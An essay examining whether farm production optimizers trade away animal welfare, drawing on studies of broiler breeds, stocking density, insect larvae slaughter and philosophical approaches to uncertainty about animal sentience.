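Broilers are the best test of these ideas, because breeders have pursued one goal for decades and several countries now raise fast and slow breeds side by side. A modern broiler reaches 2.5 kilograms in 38 days, compared with 63 in the 1960s, according to *A comparison of fast growing broiler chickens with a slower-growing breed type*. *Welfare of broilers on farm*, a 2023 opinion from the European Food Safety Authority, reports that the breast muscle has grown out of proportion to the rest of the body. As a result, many birds have weak legs and spend most of their time sitting on litter that burns their skin. It also reports that fast growth contributes to heart disease.

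Slegers, Hostens and colleagues (2024), in *Broiler flocks in production systems with slower-growing breeds and reduced stocking density*, compared 113,380 Dutch flocks from 2013 to 2021. Because Dutch law bans the preventive use of antibiotics, they took treatment as a sign of disease. Their averages, adjusted for factors such as flock size and year, were:

| | Conventional | Medium-growing | Slow-growing |
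|---|---|---|---|
| Median age at slaughter | 42 days | 50 days | 56 days |
| Mortality | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Flocks given antibiotics in the first week | 7.2% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Flocks given antibiotics later | 14.7% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| Foot lesion score (0 to 200) | 46.1 | 21.3 | 13.2 |

The conventional birds died more often even though they lived two weeks less than the slow-growing ones. Per day of life, their mortality was more than twice as high. Crowding may explain some of this, because the Dutch schemes that require slower breeds also limit stocking density. But the gap in antibiotic use already existed in the first week, when the chicks were too small to be crowded, so crowding can't explain all of it. Differences between farms or hatcheries may also have contributed.

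The mortality figures count against the view that pursuing profit protects welfare. A dead chicken is a direct loss to the farm, so any sensible profit formula includes it, yet farms still choose the breeds that die more often. Ignoring the time needed to clean the house, a farm can raise four 42-day flocks in the time it takes for three 56-day flocks. Fast breeds also need less feed per kilogram of growth. Losing an extra 1.3 birds in every hundred is a small loss compared with these gains. Lameness and sore feet also cost the farm money, but the fast breed can remain more profitable even after the software includes all those losses.

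But some of the harm may be avoidable without slower growth. Dixon (2020), in *Slow and steady wins the race*, raised 1,600 birds of four breeds in the same kind of pen. Three of the breeds grew faster than the fourth and converted feed better. Yet one of these fast breeds shared the slow breed's lower mortality and needed less culling for lameness than the other two fast breeds. Breeders might therefore be able to give survival and sound legs more weight and still keep much of the growth.

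The share of conventional flocks in the Dutch data fell from about 94 percent in 2013 to 45 percent in 2021. The change came from an animal protection society's welfare label and from supermarkets, which set limits on growth rate and density. Dutch farms still raise fast-growing birds for export, where those limits don't apply.

### Does crowding kill chickens?

The evidence on stocking density is less clear. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers*, a 2024 review, concludes that genetics affects broiler welfare more than density, lighting or feed does. Dawkins and colleagues concluded in 2004 that conditions in the broiler house matter more than density. But Dawkins also reports that crowded flocks have more lame, bruised and scratched birds.

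A Danish study separated the effects of breed and density better than the Dutch data could. AL-Saeedi, Thøfner and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, followed 33 flocks on eight farms. Four farms raised the fast-growing Ross 308 breed at two densities in turn, 33 and 41 kilograms of chicken per square metre. The other four raised the slower-growing Rustic Gold at 36. After the first week, 2.31 percent of the Ross birds died at the lower density and 1.92 percent at the higher, compared with 2.17 percent of the Rustic Gold birds. None of these differences was statistically significant.

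The two pathologists who examined the dead birds found enlarged hearts in about 34 percent of the Ross birds at either density, compared with 20 percent of the Rustic Gold. Fluid in the abdomen, which often accompanies heart failure, was also more common in the Ross birds, while kidney disease was more common in the Rustic Gold.

With only 11 flocks in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on mortality. Danish rules also allow the highest densities only on farms that meet extra conditions, including low mortality in seven flocks. Crowding might have a much larger effect in a badly run house.

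The study also examined only birds that had died. An earlier study that AL-Saeedi and colleagues cite found that chickens at lower densities showed more comfort behaviour, foraging and play. These are the parts of welfare that a profit objective is most likely to leave out. If crowding made chickens' lives worse mainly by limiting these behaviours, it would hardly change mortality or the farm's income.

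### Hungry parents and high-yielding cows

The parents of fast-growing broilers carry the same genes as their chicks but have to stay healthy long enough to breed. If they ate as much as they wanted, many would become obese, go lame, lay poorly or die early. Farms therefore severely restrict their feed while they are growing. At the strictest stage, commonly cited estimates put their feed at about a quarter to a third of what they would eat freely. The birds show signs of persistent hunger, such as pecking repeatedly at empty feeders and other objects.

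On the biological functioning view, restricting the parents' feed improves their welfare because they are healthier and live longer, whereas on the feelings view it replaces illness with hunger. A farm optimizer can't resolve this dilemma by changing the ration, because it comes from breeding for fast growth. Slower-growing parents need less restriction, but the breeding company chooses which birds to breed, and it earns its money from chicks that grow quickly.

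Breeding cows for higher output can worsen another trait even when the two don't obviously compete for a resource. McInerney noted in 2002 that the average cow gave twice as much milk as in his grandfather's day. Some of the genes that raise milk yield also raise the risk of disease, so breeders can increase that risk unknowingly just by choosing the best milkers. If the genetic correlation between yield and the risk of udder infection were 0.3, then improving a herd's genetic merit for yield by one standard deviation would raise its genetic risk of infection by 0.3 standard deviations.

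Udder infections and lameness cost dairy farmers a lot of money, so including them in a profit objective would slow the decline in cows' health. Breeders in many countries now give weight to health and fertility as well as milk. The conflict in dairy breeding came partly from an incomplete measure of profit, which better accounting can correct without anyone having to care more about cows. But breeding for profit would still allow some extra disease whenever the added milk was worth more than the treatment.

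### Does better monitoring raise both?

Production and welfare should align most closely in monitoring, because a farmer who finds a sick animal early can save both the animal and money. Farmers Weekly's *Stockmanship still vital amid rise in artificial intelligence* reports a survey of 300 British and Irish livestock farmers, 42 percent of whom used smart technology. Of those users, 76 percent said it had improved health and welfare and 64 percent had seen greater productivity, so at least 40 percent of users must have reported both. These are the opinions of people who had paid for the equipment, though, and 71 percent called the expense a drawback.

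Measured results are harder to find. On the American chicken farm described earlier, flocks that moved more also converted feed better, so one camera reading could serve both welfare and production. But this correlation doesn't show that acting on the readings improved either. Muyuan reports gains in pig health but gives no comparison with farms that lack the system. *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* (Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa, 2022) found little evidence that such technology had greatly improved welfare on commercial farms.

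Tuyttens and colleagues also report a 2019 survey of Italian farms, in which 48.6 percent had automatic systems for detecting when a cow was ready to breed and 0.2 percent had systems for monitoring how well cows walked. Lameness detection has spread since then, including to Marks and Spencer's 46 dairy farms, though it was the retailer that announced that scheme. A missed chance to breed a cow costs the farmer money within weeks, while the cost of a sore foot is spread over months and is easier to overlook.

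Robotic milking has had mixed effects. It saves labour and lets cows decide when to be milked, which Dawkins counts as giving animals more control over their surroundings. But Tuyttens and colleagues report links with the spread of udder infections and point out that robots make it harder for cows to do things together, as herds naturally do.

Better control can also raise the most profitable density. In the barn example, each extra animal per square metre cost the others 8 cents each. Suppose software manages the air and litter well enough to cut this to 4 cents. At the old density of 12.5, each animal's margin would rise from 1 euro to 1.50, and the animals would presumably be healthier. But the most profitable density would double to 25, where the margin is again 1 euro per animal. The farm would have used the whole improvement to keep more animals. A limit on density would prevent this,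 as would a large enough welfare term in the objective.

### Larvae, flies and meat grinders

Farmed insects raise the same conflicts, with added uncertainty about whether they feel anything. The best numbers on density come from *Grinding as a slaughter method for farmed black soldier fly (Hermetia illucens)* (Barrett, Miranda and colleagues, 2024). To get larvae of two sizes, the team put about 10,000 in some pans and about 20,000 in others, with 8 kilograms of feed in each pan. The larvae weighed about 0.174 grams each in the less crowded pans and about 0.107 grams in the fuller ones. If the same share survived in both, the fuller pans produced about 2.1 kilograms of larvae each and the others about 1.7.

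Doubling the number of larvae made each one 39 percent lighter and the harvest 23 percent heavier, much as in the barn example. Each larva in the fuller pans also had half as much feed, so the lower weight could be due to crowding, lack of food or both. A smaller larva isn't necessarily badly off, and some crowding may suit larvae, which gather in groups to feed. But a farm that sells larvae by weight has a reason to fill its pans well past the point where each larva grows best.

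Production and welfare align more often on diet, because badly fed larvae grow slowly. They can conflict when feed is very cheap or when the farm is paid to take waste. In the second case, the farm may earn more with a poor diet and slow growth than with a good diet it has to buy.

Farms often give adult black soldier flies water but no food. People long believed that the adults didn't eat, and they can mate and lay eggs using reserves they built up as larvae. Experiments later showed that adults can feed and that sugar helps them live longer. A farm needs adults only for their eggs, so an optimizer would add sugar only if the extra eggs paid for it. The evidence of sentience is stronger for adults than for larvae, so farms may be withholding food from the flies most likely to feel hunger. Adults are also a tiny fraction of the flies on a farm, so feeding them should cost little.

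Slaughter affects every larva that reaches harvest. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* (Sánchez-Velázquez and Hernández-Álvarez, 2026) reports that the industry chooses its methods mainly for efficiency and cost. Some British insect farmers choose freezing because it seems gentle, like a cold night, but the American Veterinary Medical Association warns that an insect's nervous system may stay active for a long time as it cools. A brief dip in boiling water probably kills faster. It also better preserves product quality, because it destroys enzymes that survive freezing and go on breaking down the larvae's fat in storage.

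Grinding can be quick, but only with the right settings. Barrett and colleagues first cut individual larvae with a razor blade in one of their 12 body segments, then poked them a second later to see whether they still made controlled movements. Very few died instantly from a single cut. The team then fed 500-gram batches of larvae through a standard meat grinder, checked where the blade had cut them, and used the razor results to estimate how many had died within a second. The grinder's plate came with holes of three sizes:

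| Hole diameter | Larvae stuck at the blade | Instant deaths among those that got through | Instant deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 mm | 15% | 99% | 84% |
| 5.5 mm | 10% | 85% | 76% |
| 12 mm | 9% | 59% | 54% |

Finer holes keep larvae at the blade until it has cut them into smaller pieces. With the finest plate, only 84 percent of all larvae died instantly, because some got stuck and almost none of those did. The team recommends running vegetables or dead larvae through the machine at the end to push the last ones out, which could raise the share to 99 percent. Sticking is probably a smaller problem in a factory, because it happens at the end of a run and a longer run leaves a smaller share of its larvae behind.

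The plates made no significant difference to how fast the larvae came out. Maximizing throughput would therefore give no reason to prefer one plate to another, and the farm might choose whichever gave the texture its customers wanted. For every billion larvae, the coarse plate would leave about 460 million alive for at least a second, while the fine plate with a filler would leave about 10 million. Since production doesn't conflict with welfare here, giving even a very small weight to a quick death would lead the optimizer to choose the fine plate with a filler, unless buyers insisted on a coarse product.

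Even the best settings may not make grinding painless. Larvae spent almost four seconds in the machine, and about 6 percent of those left in the tube ahead of the blade already had visible injuries. Barrett and colleagues treat controlled movement as a sign that a larva is still alive, even though headless animals can make such movements too. They argue that anyone cautious enough to want humane slaughter should be equally cautious about when death occurs.

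### When the trade-off is systematic

Maximizing production systematically trades away welfare when neglecting some part of welfare costs the farm less than providing it, and no law, contract or buyer prevents the neglect. A better optimizer will then do more harm, because it will find the profitable neglect more reliably than a busy manager would. Rapid growth in chickens meets these conditions wherever buyers don't limit it. So does reducing floor space, up to the density at which crowding starts to cost more than the extra animals bring in. Crowding larvae in pans probably does too, if larvae can feel.

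Maximizing production does not systematically trade away welfare when the problem is infections, bad air or dangerous heat, because most farms would gain by handling these better. A stronger optimizer should help the animals in these cases even if nobody programmed it to. There is also no systematic trade-off in choices like the grinder plate, where profit gives no reason to prefer one option and the animals' treatment depends on habit or on what the machine's supplier happened to fit.

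Dawkins (2025), in *Smart farming and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, sets three conditions for the technology to improve animals' lives. The public and the industry must accept that automated measures capture what they mean by good welfare. Scientific evidence must show that the technology improves welfare on commercial farms. The technology must also bring financial, environmental or other benefits that convince the industry that putting welfare first is worthwhile.

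Cameras that detect lameness come closest to meeting the first condition. The second remains mostly unmet because research has concentrated on detection. For example, *The benefits of smart farming* (Dawkins, Ellwood and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated measures of flock behaviour indicate chicken welfare earlier and more accurately.

The third condition is the hardest to meet because it fails wherever profit and welfare conflict. A farmer may buy a cough detector for its financial benefits, but has no financial reason to leave a third of the barn empty when filling it is profitable. Oxford's summary of the paper, *Smart farming & artificial intelligence*, acknowledges that technology which doesn't pay for itself will need "other business models". A large buyer can pay for development, as McDonald's has done by co-funding a four-million-dollar programme on monitoring broilers. Dutch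 supermarkets went further by setting limits on growth rate and stocking density for the chicken they would buy, so farms had to look for profit within those limits.

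## How much should an animal count when nobody knows whether it feels?

Someone deciding how to treat farmed animals can be unsure about two things. A farm manager whose black soldier fly larvae are heating up towards 39.7°C, the temperature at which they start to thrash, may not know whether the heat feels like anything to them. This is uncertainty about sentience, which is a question of fact even though nobody can yet check the answer. The same manager may have no doubt that a hen with nowhere to dust-bathe is frustrated, but not know whether her frustration is a good enough reason to give up income. This is moral uncertainty. A complete theory of consciousness would resolve the first uncertainty but not the second.

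People often confuse whether an animal feels with how much its feelings matter. "Insects don't matter" can mean that insects feel nothing, or that their feelings are unimportant. Evidence such as crickets grooming a burned antenna bears only on whether insects feel.

### Multiplying the guesses

The simplest way to handle uncertainty about sentience is to treat it as an insurer treats the risk of fire, by multiplying how bad the outcome would be by how likely it is. For a change in how a farm keeps its animals,

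expected change in welfare = *N* × *p* × *r* × *c* × *t*.

Here *N* is the number of animals and *p* is the probability that they are sentient. Their welfare range, *r*, is the difference between the best and the worst they can feel, relative to the same difference in another species. The change improves or worsens their welfare by a share *c* of that range, for a time *t*.

Take 100 million larvae with a 10 percent chance of being sentient. If a sentient larva has a thousandth of a chicken's welfare range, they count for as much as

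100,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 10,000 chickens.

If a larva's welfare range is a hundredth of a chicken's, 10 million larvae count for as much as 100,000 chickens. If it is a thousandth, they count for as much as 10,000. Suppose an animal charity can pay either to improve the lives of 50,000 chickens or to make a similar improvement, relative to their range, for all the larvae. With the lower guess, helping the chickens does five times as much good. With the higher guess, helping the larvae does twice as much good. No experiment can yet distinguish a thousandth from a hundredth, so whoever chooses the number decides which animals get help.

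The probability of sentience can affect the result less than the welfare range does. Raising the probability from 10 percent to certainty multiplies the result by ten, while guesses about the welfare range can easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

The answer also depends on how long each animal is farmed. Larvae at the factory that Muinde and colleagues studied spent 10 to 17 days in the rearing beds, while a conventional Dutch broiler lives for 42 days. If a larva spends 14 days on the farm, then under the lower guess the 100 million larvae together count as much as about 3,300 whole chicken lives.

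The guesses cancel out, though, when a farm compares two ways of helping the same animals. In the meat grinder example, for every 100 million larvae, the coarse plate leaves about 45 million more alive for at least a second than the fine plate with a filler does. If each lives exactly one second longer, and that second counts at the larva's full welfare range, the total is about 520 larva-days. Improving the larvae's 14 days in the beds by 1 percent of their range would be worth 14 million larva-days, or about 27,000 times as much. That ratio is the same whether the chance of sentience is 1 percent or 90 percent, but it assumes that pain adds up evenly over time. Still, anyone worried about farmed larvae should probably spend more effort on heat, crowding and food than on slaughter.

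### How Rethink Priorities got its numbers

The best-known estimates of welfare ranges come from Rethink Priorities, which in 2023 published figures for 11 farmed species as fractions of the human range. It assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. It also assumed that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Under these moral assumptions, a chicken's pain counts for less than a person's only if it is less intense.

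Nobody can measure how intense a chicken's pain is, so the team started from what pleasure and pain might be for. These feelings might mark things as good or bad, let an animal compare options on a common scale, or help it learn. The team then chose about a hundred traits related to those functions, such as the ability to stop repeating a response that no longer earns a reward. Reviewers searched the literature for each trait in each species and rated it from "likely no" to "likely yes", or "unknown" if they found nothing.

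Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes how the team turned the verdicts into numbers. In each of 10,000 simulations, the program drew a probability for every trait. A "likely yes" gave a probability between 75 and 100 percent, and an "unknown" gave zero. It then drew at random, with that probability, whether the animal had the trait. Traits that the team was confident about counted five times as much as the rest. In the simplest model, the welfare range of a sentient animal is

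*r* = animal's score / human's score,

where humans are assumed to have every trait. Other models put the scores through a different formula, for example by cubing them first. The team gave eight such models equal weight, and added a ninth based on the number of neurons.

It also adjusted for how fast an animal experiences time. Some animals can see rapid flickering in a light that looks steady to people, which might mean they have more experience per second. The team estimated a 70 percent chance that such differences in speed are real and morally relevant, and a 40 percent chance that flicker vision tracks them, so it gave the adjustment a weight of 0.7 × 0.4 = 28 percent.

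Finally, the team multiplied each welfare range by the probability that the animal is sentient. That probability began with three researchers' own estimates from 2019. The team compared the animal's traits with those that people can show unconsciously, and scaled the starting estimate by

(animal's trait score / score for unconscious human processes)^¼.

Duffy calls the exponent somewhat arbitrary and considers a half or a sixth equally defensible. If a fly scored half as high as unconscious human processes, an exponent of a quarter would cut its starting probability by 16 percent, and an exponent of a half by 29 percent.

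These are the results for three animals, with the human range set at 1. The last three columns already account for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

| | Average probability of sentience | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Shrimp | 0.43 (borrowed from crabs) | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.29 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |

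The upper figure for chickens is more than 400 times the lower one. The range for shrimp runs from zero to above the human figure, partly because of the flicker adjustment.

The ratio of the two medians makes a black soldier fly count for about 4 percent as much as a chicken. At that rate, the 100 million larvae would count the same as 3.9 million chickens, nearly 400 times the lower figure in the example above. At the flies' 5th percentile instead of their median, the larvae would count for nothing.

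However, the estimates are for adult flies. The project's researchers thought larvae were less likely than adults to be sentient and could probably feel less, but they saw no plausible argument that an adult matters a thousand times more than a larva.

Rethink Priorities trusts its broader conclusions more than the table. It is 65 percent confident that the farmed vertebrates it studied, if sentient, have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of a human's. It is only 60 percent confident that the invertebrates, if sentient, are within a factor of a hundred of the farmed vertebrates. It therefore considers a sentient fly likely to have at least about a hundredth of a chicken's welfare range, which is well above a thousandth.

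The project became a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, in 2024. Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method is unchanged. The book's averages are 0.40 for chickens and 0.073 for black soldier flies, up from 0.33 and 0.044 in Duffy's tables. The book covers fewer species and has no estimates for larvae.

### How far to trust the estimates

Critics often complain that these numbers are made up. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, calls the project the most comprehensive attempt so far to compare welfare across species, but thinks many people who use its figures trust them far too much.

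Some of the known biases make the figures too low. Because "unknown" counts as absent, an animal loses points for any trait nobody has studied in it. Fruit flies get an average probability of sentience of 0.45 and black soldier flies get 0.29, although the team took the black soldier fly's starting estimate from the fruit fly. Much of that gap probably reflects a century of research on fruit flies. Other biases make the figures too high. The reviewers found few studies showing that an animal lacked a trait, and they scored each trait as either present or absent, so an animal that barely manages a task can get the same credit as one that excels. Rethink Priorities accepts that a discount of 25 to 50 percent for missing negative results might be reasonable, but not one of 90 percent.

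Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories other than hedonism, so replacing hedonism would probably change the gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. But a factor of ten was enough to reverse the charity's choice between larvae and chickens.

The deeper problem is how to convert an animal's traits into an estimate of how intensely it might feel. An animal that scores a fifth as high as a human has a welfare range of 0.2 in the simplest model, but 0.008 if the scores are cubed. Nothing known about animals favours one formula over the other. The team's median estimate is higher for bees than for salmon. The team itself finds this implausible, but kept the result because it had no principled way to correct it.

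Rethink Priorities replies that its figures are placeholders for decisions that can't wait. That is fair, because refusing to use a number doesn't avoid guessing. A farm that spends nothing on its larvae's welfare is acting as if they count for roughly zero. But this only justifies using rough numbers to see which decisions stay the same across the whole range of estimates. If a measure is worth its cost even when a larva counts for a ten-thousandth as much as a chicken, a farm can adopt it without a more exact figure. If the answer changes within the range, the farm shouldn't decide by the median alone.

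### Birch's proportionate precautions

Jonathan Birch, whose team drew up the eight criteria for sentience, thinks the decision shouldn't depend on multiplying an animal's welfare by the probability that it is sentient. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he starts from a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, whether on purpose or through negligence, which he expects nearly everyone to accept. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if people take weaker precautions than the risk calls for.

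*Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) applies this duty to animals that may feel nothing by classifying each as a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. An animal is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known to identify welfare risks and design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of that standard, but further research could plausibly change its status, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

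Birch counts all adult insects as sentience candidates, but insect larvae and the group of shrimps that includes most farmed species only as investigation priorities. His rule therefore calls for precautions more clearly on a cricket farm than on a black soldier fly farm, which raises larvae, although the fly farm may hold far more animals. Where no welfare rules exist, he proposes that companies should need a licence to farm animals in either category, and that they should have to follow a code of good practice and help pay for the research behind it.

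A realistic possibility doesn't justify any precaution whatever. Birch wants the response to be proportionate, and he wants a citizens' panel to judge this, ideally with at least 150 members who represent the population. Suppose a panel is considering a ban on cricket farming, a limit on crowding combined with faster slaughter, or no action. It would put four questions to each option:

- Is it permissible in principle, given human rights law and the panel's shared values?
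- Is it adequate, meaning that it reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, failing that, by as much as any permissible option could?
- Is it reasonably necessary, or does it impose costs beyond what an adequate response requires?
- Is it consistent with how society treats other animals, unless evidence justifies the difference?

If the panel found that limits and faster slaughter were adequate, a ban would fail the test of necessity. To meet the test of consistency, the panel would have to discuss why British law protects crabs but not crickets. Scientists would advise the panel on how likely each option was to reduce harm, but not on how much risk to accept. Parliament could then adopt, change or reject the panel's recommendations.

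Birch wants to involve the public mainly because such different harms and benefits usually can't be measured on a common scale. A farmer's lost income and a cricket's possible pain can be weighed in many ways, and experts who produce a single total build their own values into it. He took part in public panels on genome editing for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, and was impressed. Panel members worried that breeding disease-resistant animals would make the trend towards intensive farming harder to reverse, while the council's expert report treated intensive farming as entrenched. This is one participant's impression of one exercise, but the members raised a point that a cost-benefit calculation could easily have missed.

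Critics have questioned whether the framework is as neutral as Birch intends. He accepts that reasonable people may believe all living things are conscious, yet his framework doesn't count plants as sentience candidates. In a commentary on the book, Lakhany argues that a neutral framework would have to include all life and so would give no guidance, while one that includes only what scientific evidence supports takes a side in the dispute about consciousness. This objection is sound, but it weakens the claim of neutrality more than it weakens the policy. A government has to decide which living things to consider, and studies of nerves and behaviour are a better basis for that decision than most.

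A bigger difficulty is that people who fear different things will disagree about what is "proportionate". Zuradzki points out that different forms of risk aversion lead to different policies. Someone who most wants to avoid the worst possible outcome will spend heavily on insects, because a trillion suffering insects would be a catastrophe, while someone who most wants to avoid wasting money will spend it on pigs, which almost certainly feel. Fischer and colleagues note that the duty to avoid excessive risks has little practical meaning until somebody decides which risks are excessive. Birch leaves that decision to the panel, so his framework doesn't specify how much a cricket's welfare should count.

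### A one-in-a-thousand chance

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who helped launch the New York Declaration with Birch, sets a lower bar. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), he argues that people should give at least some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering morally. In an earlier paper on whether AI systems might be conscious, Sebo and Robert Long (2023) used one in a thousand as the threshold for the sake of argument. People already restrict risks of about that size to humans. For example, a driver with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a pedestrian on each trip should not drive.

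Larvae almost certainly meet this standard. Even the 5th percentile of the estimates for adult black soldier flies is about 8 percent, and at that pessimistic figure a larva would pass if it were only an eightieth as likely as an adult to be sentient. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting any of the adult invertebrates it studied below 1 percent. Much simpler animals also pass, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has a median of 0.4 percent in Duffy's tables.

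An animal that passes the threshold gets some weight, but possibly very little. Sebo's rule stops a farm from ignoring its larvae but doesn't set how much it should spend on them. Before recommending precautions, Birch also wants evidence good enough to show which ones would help. This requirement matters for larvae, because a farm can be sure that it ought to consider them without knowing whether they would prefer more space.

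### When the doubt is about ethics

None of these rules helps the manager who knows that the hen is frustrated and wonders whether it matters. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that people should treat doubt about ethics much as they treat doubt about facts. Each moral theory makes an option more or less choiceworthy, meaning that it gives stronger or weaker reasons to choose it. A person should pick the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

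EC(*a*) = Σ *C*(*T*) × *CW*(*a*, *T*),

where *C*(*T*) is the person's confidence in theory *T*, and *CW*(*a*, *T*) is the choiceworthiness of option *a* if *T* is correct.

Suppose the manager is 70 percent confident that only people's interests count and 30 percent confident that hens' interests count as well. She is deciding whether to add more hens to the house. On the people-only view, the added income makes this worth +10, compared with 0 for leaving the house as it is. On the view that includes hens, the harm outweighs the income and the total is −40. The expected choiceworthiness of adding hens is

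0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5,

so she shouldn't add them, even though she thinks it's probably fine.

The −40 is a problem because the two views are different theories, and nothing guarantees that a unit on one equals a unit on the other. If a unit on the view that includes hens were worth half as much, the sum would be 7 − 6 = +1, and she should add the hens. One way to make the units comparable is to set the value of the farm's income, which counts on both views, at 10 on each. This is reasonable, but it gives the most influence to the view on which the most is at stake. With 99 percent confidence in the people-only view and 1 percent in a view that put the harm at −5,000, she still should not add the hens, because the harm weighted by confidence would be 50 and the benefit only 9.9.

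The decision about the hens depends on how the theories are made comparable. Where theories can't be compared directly, MacAskill and his co-authors suggest rescaling them so that each has the same variance across the options. With only two options, each theory then counts in proportion to our confidence in it, so the people-only view wins by 70 to 30 and the decision goes against the hens.

A moral parliament avoids the exchange rate. Nick Bostrom and Ord proposed the idea, and Toby Newberry and Ord developed it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). The manager imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. Here, 70 delegates hold that only people count, and 30 hold that hens count too. The delegates bargain over many decisions at once. The hens' delegates might give way on the number of birds, which strongly affects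 the farm's income, in return for dust baths and gentler handling, which cost less. To keep the majority from winning every vote, the delegates bargain as though a lottery would decide each issue, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

This fits how people with mixed convictions often behave, and no theory can dominate just because the stakes would be huge if it were true. But the outcome depends on which decisions are considered together and how well the imaginary delegates bargain. A single yes-or-no decision leaves them nothing to trade. The delegates who care about animals must still decide how much a larva counts compared with a hen, so a parliament still requires some estimate of sentience and welfare range.

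### Do small animals swamp everything else?

A well-known problem with expected value is that large enough numbers can outweigh any probability, however small. If each of the 79 to 94 billion insects alive on farms at any one time counted for 0.013 of a human, the median for black soldier flies, together they would count for more than a billion people. Most readers will see this as a reason to doubt the method.

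Wild animals make the problem worse. In 2019 van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated that the world's topsoil contains about 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes, the group of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. If each counted for one ten-billionth of a human, together they would count as much as 44 billion people, over five times the number alive. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* concludes that, on the assumptions behind Rethink Priorities' main estimates, the effects of our choices on microorganisms outweigh those on nematodes, farmed animals and humans.

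One reply is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as people do when they cross a road or board a plane. But any cut-off is arbitrary, and a chance just below it would count for nothing even if it affected a trillion times as many animals. A cut-off for tiny probabilities also wouldn't exclude farmed insects, because a 10 or 30 percent chance of sentience isn't tiny. A doctor who ignored a 10 percent chance that a patient could feel the operation would be negligent.

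Another reply is that the method applies only to some animals. Fischer doesn't think the project's approach works for silkworms or simpler organisms, because its list of traits was designed for animals with more complex brains. This caution is sensible, but it only means that nobody has a good estimate for nematodes, not that their true weight is zero.

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023), Sebo instead suggests that utilitarians should accept in theory that vast numbers of small animals could matter more than we do, but may be able to avoid some of the implications in practice. Nobody knows what would make a nematode's life better, and an attempt to help could easily backfire. People also need to look after themselves and their societies to be of much help to other animals. This reply is more persuasive for wild animals than for insect farms, because a farm controls its larvae's heat, food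 and space and can find out how they respond.

### Views that refuse to add

Some people reject the calculation because they object to adding up harms at all. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), the American philosopher Tom Regan argued that certain animals have rights that no total of benefits to others can override. These animals have beliefs, desires, memories and a sense of their own future, and Regan was most confident that mammals past their first year qualify. On his view, it is wrong to trade a pig's interests against cheaper pork, however much weight the pig gets, and the remedy is to stop farming pigs. Insects probably don't meet his standard, so a rights-based view can protect pigs far more than an expected-value calculation would, and larvae far less.

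The usual reply is that harms sometimes have to be added up. If a vet can save one hen or a thousand, nearly everyone thinks she should save the thousand. Under a compromise in recent ethics, harms add up only when they are similar in size. On that view, a billion faint discomforts never outweigh one person's agony, but a billion larvae still matter more than a thousand larvae. The welfare range then determines whether a larva's worst pain is large enough to be weighed against a chicken's, and the number of larvae matters in that comparison only if it is.

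Other views give animals little weight or none. Immanuel Kant held that we owe duties only to rational beings, and that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people crueller to each other. The philosopher Peter Carruthers reaches a similar position by treating morality as a set of rules that rational people would agree on. Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), holds that animals count, but that the same amount of welfare matters less in a creature with simpler mental capacities. Rethink Priorities finds such a hierarchy very hard to defend, but accepts that anyone who believes in one should discount its estimates.

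These views affect some farm decisions more than others. Someone who gives the animals no weight has a reason to oppose a change that would cost the farm money, but no reason to oppose one that costs nothing, as with the choice of grinder plate. When a change is free, even slight confidence that the animals matter is enough to decide in its favour.

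## How could an optimizer be built to take this uncertainty into account?

A developer can prefer the fine grinder plate without knowing how likely larvae are to feel, because the plate costs the farm almost nothing. Most kinder settings cost more, so developers have to account for the uncertainty in a limit, in the objective, or in a choice that the software leaves to a person. Engineers and economists have built several designs of these kinds for pigs, sheep, chickens and cattle, whose sentience few people doubt. No published farm optimizer seems to include a probability that its animals can feel.

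### Limits the software may not cross

The simplest design is a constraint, such as a cap of 11 animals per square metre. The developer needs something the farm can measure and a limit on it. Uncertainty about sentience affects only the choice of limit. Until somebody changes that limit, the software behaves the same way whether the animals have a 5 percent or a 95 percent chance of being sentient. Such a rule has the large advantage of being easy for an inspector to check.

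*Animal welfare and economic optimisation of farrowing systems* (Vosough Ahmadi, Stott and colleagues) applied limits of this kind to housing for sows giving birth. In Britain and many other countries, most sows spend this time closely confined in a farrowing crate. The program searched for the most profitable version of the crate, of a simple pen and of a purpose-designed pen, subject to welfare requirements for space, bedding and temperature. Welfare scientists estimated how each requirement would affect productivity. British researchers later compared crates with a designed pen in a study of more than 450 sows and estimated that the pen would raise production costs by about 1.6 percent.

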